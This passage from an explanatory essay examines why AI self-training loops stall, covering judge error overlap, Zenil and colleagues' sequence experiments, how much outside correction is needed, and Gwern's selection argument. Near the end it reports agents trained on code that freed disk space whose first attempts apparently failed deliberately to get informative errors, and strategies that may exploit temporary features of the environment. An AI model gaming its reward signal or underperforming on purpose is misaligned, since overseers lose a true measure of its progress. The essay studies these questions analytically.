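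| Round | Accuracy if the judge's mistakes are random each time | Accuracy if the judge always misses the same wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 83% | 59% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |

If the judge's mistakes are random, the model could have identified the right answer at the start by judging each answer many times, so filtering gradually brings out information the model already had. If the judge always misses the same wrong answers, those are the only wrong ones left after the first round. The model can then no longer recognise anything better than what it produces, and further rounds don't improve it. Wang, Li and colleagues cite the closing of this gap between what a model can recognise and what it produces as one existing explanation for why self-training stalls.

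Most judges probably make both kinds of mistake. Rajput and colleagues found that their judge missed a larger share of a student model's errors when the student was more capable, which would close the gap sooner.

The gap also depends on the subject. Liu, Qi and colleagues expect it to be large in mathematics and very small in grammar correction. They suggest it may be reversed in healthcare, where judging a treatment could be harder than proposing one.

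They also cite a theorem that quantifies the gap for one-way permutations, functions that rearrange all strings of n binary digits in a way that is easy to compute but hard to undo. With unlimited computing time, the input and output can each be determined exactly from the other. With limited time, predicting the input from the output is harder than the reverse, and the difference grows at least as fast as log n. The theorem assumes that one-way permutations exist, which is widely believed but unproven.

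Using a different model as the judge might reduce the overlap in mistakes, but evidence from Zenil and colleagues suggests that some overlap would remain. They tested 26 versions of language models from five families on sequences produced by simple rules. In the part of the predictions that no combination of those rules could explain, the average correlation was 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. The finding is tentative because the researchers chose this comparison after another one had found no family effect. They also tested how models predict digits, not how they judge answers.

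### A closed loop beside two loops with true feedback

Zenil and colleagues also tested what true feedback adds to a loop. They took 48 target sequences of 0s and 1s from their list of 11,250 rules. A program received the first eight digits of a target and searched for a rule that fitted them. Each of the next 14 rounds added one digit to its evidence. The three versions of the loop differed in where that digit came from.

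| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 further digits | Targets identified exactly | Average rounds to identify the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's current rule | 53.8% | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| The true sequence, where the leading rules disagreed most | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

Random guessing would get about 50% of the digits right. The averages count each failure as 15 rounds.

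In all three loops, the program's rule agreed perfectly with the evidence the program had accepted. Self-consistency therefore couldn't distinguish the loop that made almost no progress from the two that succeeded.

The closed loop's failure follows almost directly from its design. The program records its rule's own predictions as evidence, so the rule always fits. The other results are close to what a simple calculation gives. If each true digit halved the number of possible rules, the first eight would leave about 44 of the 11,250, and five or six more would leave one. The program that chose which digits to check needed five more on average.

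Real training is much messier than this experiment, in which the program searched a list that contained the right answer and received feedback that was never wrong. A true digit also gives more information than most verification does. If the program learns that 0 is wrong, it knows the digit is 1, but a language model that learns its proof is wrong still has to find a correct one. The closed loop also had no separate ability to judge its guesses, so it couldn't benefit from a generation–verification gap as language models sometimes do.

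The experiment clearly illustrates the bound, but it gives little indication of how far a language model could improve by checking itself. It also can't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that self-improvement is "not near without symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues use that term to mean building and testing explicit models, such as programs or equations. Their definition includes neural networks that do this, so the claim rules out less than it appears to.

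### How little outside correction is enough

Few loops receive a true answer in every round. Zenil and colleagues analyze a simple case in which each round mixes some of the true distribution into the model's own. If the true distribution's share in a round is α, a fraction 1 − α of the previous error remains. Multiplying these fractions across rounds gives the fraction of the original error that is left.

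| Outside share in successive rounds | Error left after 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50% | 50% |

The outside share can shrink towards zero and still remove all the error, provided the shares add up to an unlimited total. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … meet this condition, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … have a finite sum and leave half the original error permanently.

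The same rule explains the stricter condition that Turgeman and Tirer found when developers keep all their old data. By round t, the newest batch is 1/t of the total, so outside data that makes up a share α of that batch makes up only α/t of the total. The sum of these α/t shares over all rounds grows without limit if α falls like 1/ln t, but stays finite if α falls like 1/√t.

Outside correction can also come from selection, which eliminates failures without supplying examples. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes many systems as having two levels. A fast inner process, such as a company's planning or an animal's brain, learns from signals that may be misleading. A slow outer test, such as bankruptcy or death, eventually removes inner processes that go badly wrong.

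The outer test provides too little information to guide most of the learning. A company whose only feedback was whether it went bankrupt would get one bit of information about the combined effect of millions of decisions. Gwern's example from AI is a population of 30 DeepMind agents that learned to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned quickly from rewards for events during a match. After each set of matches, an outer process replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones and adjusted how much reward each event earned. An agent that collected points without helping its team win would therefore eventually be replaced. Similarly, Kieto's battle-game policy learned in a simulator, while real wins determined which version to keep.

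Selection produces lasting improvement only if good traits survive copying. Gwern argues that this is why companies don't evolve as species do. Companies differ from one another and the market eliminates some of them, but a successful company can't make an accurate copy of itself.

A standard calculation from population genetics shows how strong the outer test must be. Suppose agents with a useful habit leave 10% more successors than agents without it, but the inner training destroys the habit in a fraction u of those successors each round. The share of agents with the habit eventually settles at 1 − 11u. If u is 2%, 78% of agents have the habit. If u is above about 9%, the habit dies out, even though the outer test favours it in every round.

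Gwern makes a similar point about human traditions. Farmers got regular feedback that mattered for survival, and their practices became reasonably good. Traditional healers seldom got clear feedback, because patients often recover or die regardless of treatment, and Gwern thinks hardly any of their remedies work.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, puts more weight on internal selection. He describes open-ended learning as generating ideas, selecting among them and accumulating those that survive. He argues that people can tell whether ideas make sense together in any subject. People progressed from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains and no outside intelligence to teach them. This is good evidence that a learner can do without a teacher, but weaker evidence for closed loops, because failed tools and experiments also corrected people's ideas.

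In early 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available AI models lacked the full combination because they didn't accumulate what they selected. A person who notices a mistake can permanently abandon the belief, but a model's parameters didn't change after a conversation. Agents that keep notes and libraries of skills now accumulate some of what they select, though how much this helps depends on how well they select.

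### Survival as the only test

Dodgson and colleagues tried to select training data using only the outer test, by training agents only on code that had gained disk space. They trained two lineages besides the one that improved over 13 versions. All three used the data from every earlier version until version 5, then followed different rules. The table gives the average number of megabytes gained per run in separate tests.

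| Training data after version 5 | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 11 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all earlier versions | 5,211 | 19,940 | 21,450 | 25,570 |
| From the three latest versions | 5,697 | 10,350 | 13,957 | 14,938 |
| From the three best earlier versions | 7,293 | 14,689 | 17,491 | 9,506 |

The lineage trained on its best earlier data collapsed at version 12. Dodgson and colleagues think it was combining strategies that suited different past conditions and didn't work together. That is plausible, but each rule had only one lineage, and chance clearly had a large effect, since the lineages already differed by almost a factor of two at version 5, when all three were still following the same rule.

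A more basic objection is that selection for survival removes false beliefs only when they lead to worse actions. Suppose an animal uses one unit of energy when it flees and loses 100 when it stays near a predator. Fleeing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If every rustle in the grass carries a higher risk than that, an animal that believes every rustle is a predator survives as well as one that knows most are harmless and flees anyway.

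Dodgson and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Their test measures whether a strategy gains space now, so it can't distinguish a reliable strategy from one that exploits a temporary feature of the environment. The agents also had more guidance than the paper's title suggests, since their instructions were to find and free up space.

One change in the agents' behaviour shows how hard it can be to tell what survival has selected for. As training continued, their first attempts at code failed more often, and in two lineages the success rate of first attempts fell to zero. Dodgson and colleagues believe the agents were failing deliberately to obtain informative error messages. But each successful run added all of its prompts and responses to the training data. Runs with failed attempts had more of these, so they would have taken up more of the next training set whether or not the failures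 were useful.

The training didn't improve the agents' general programming ability. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the untrained model solved 77.6% on the first attempt, while the final versions of the three lineages solved between 74.1% and 75.6%.
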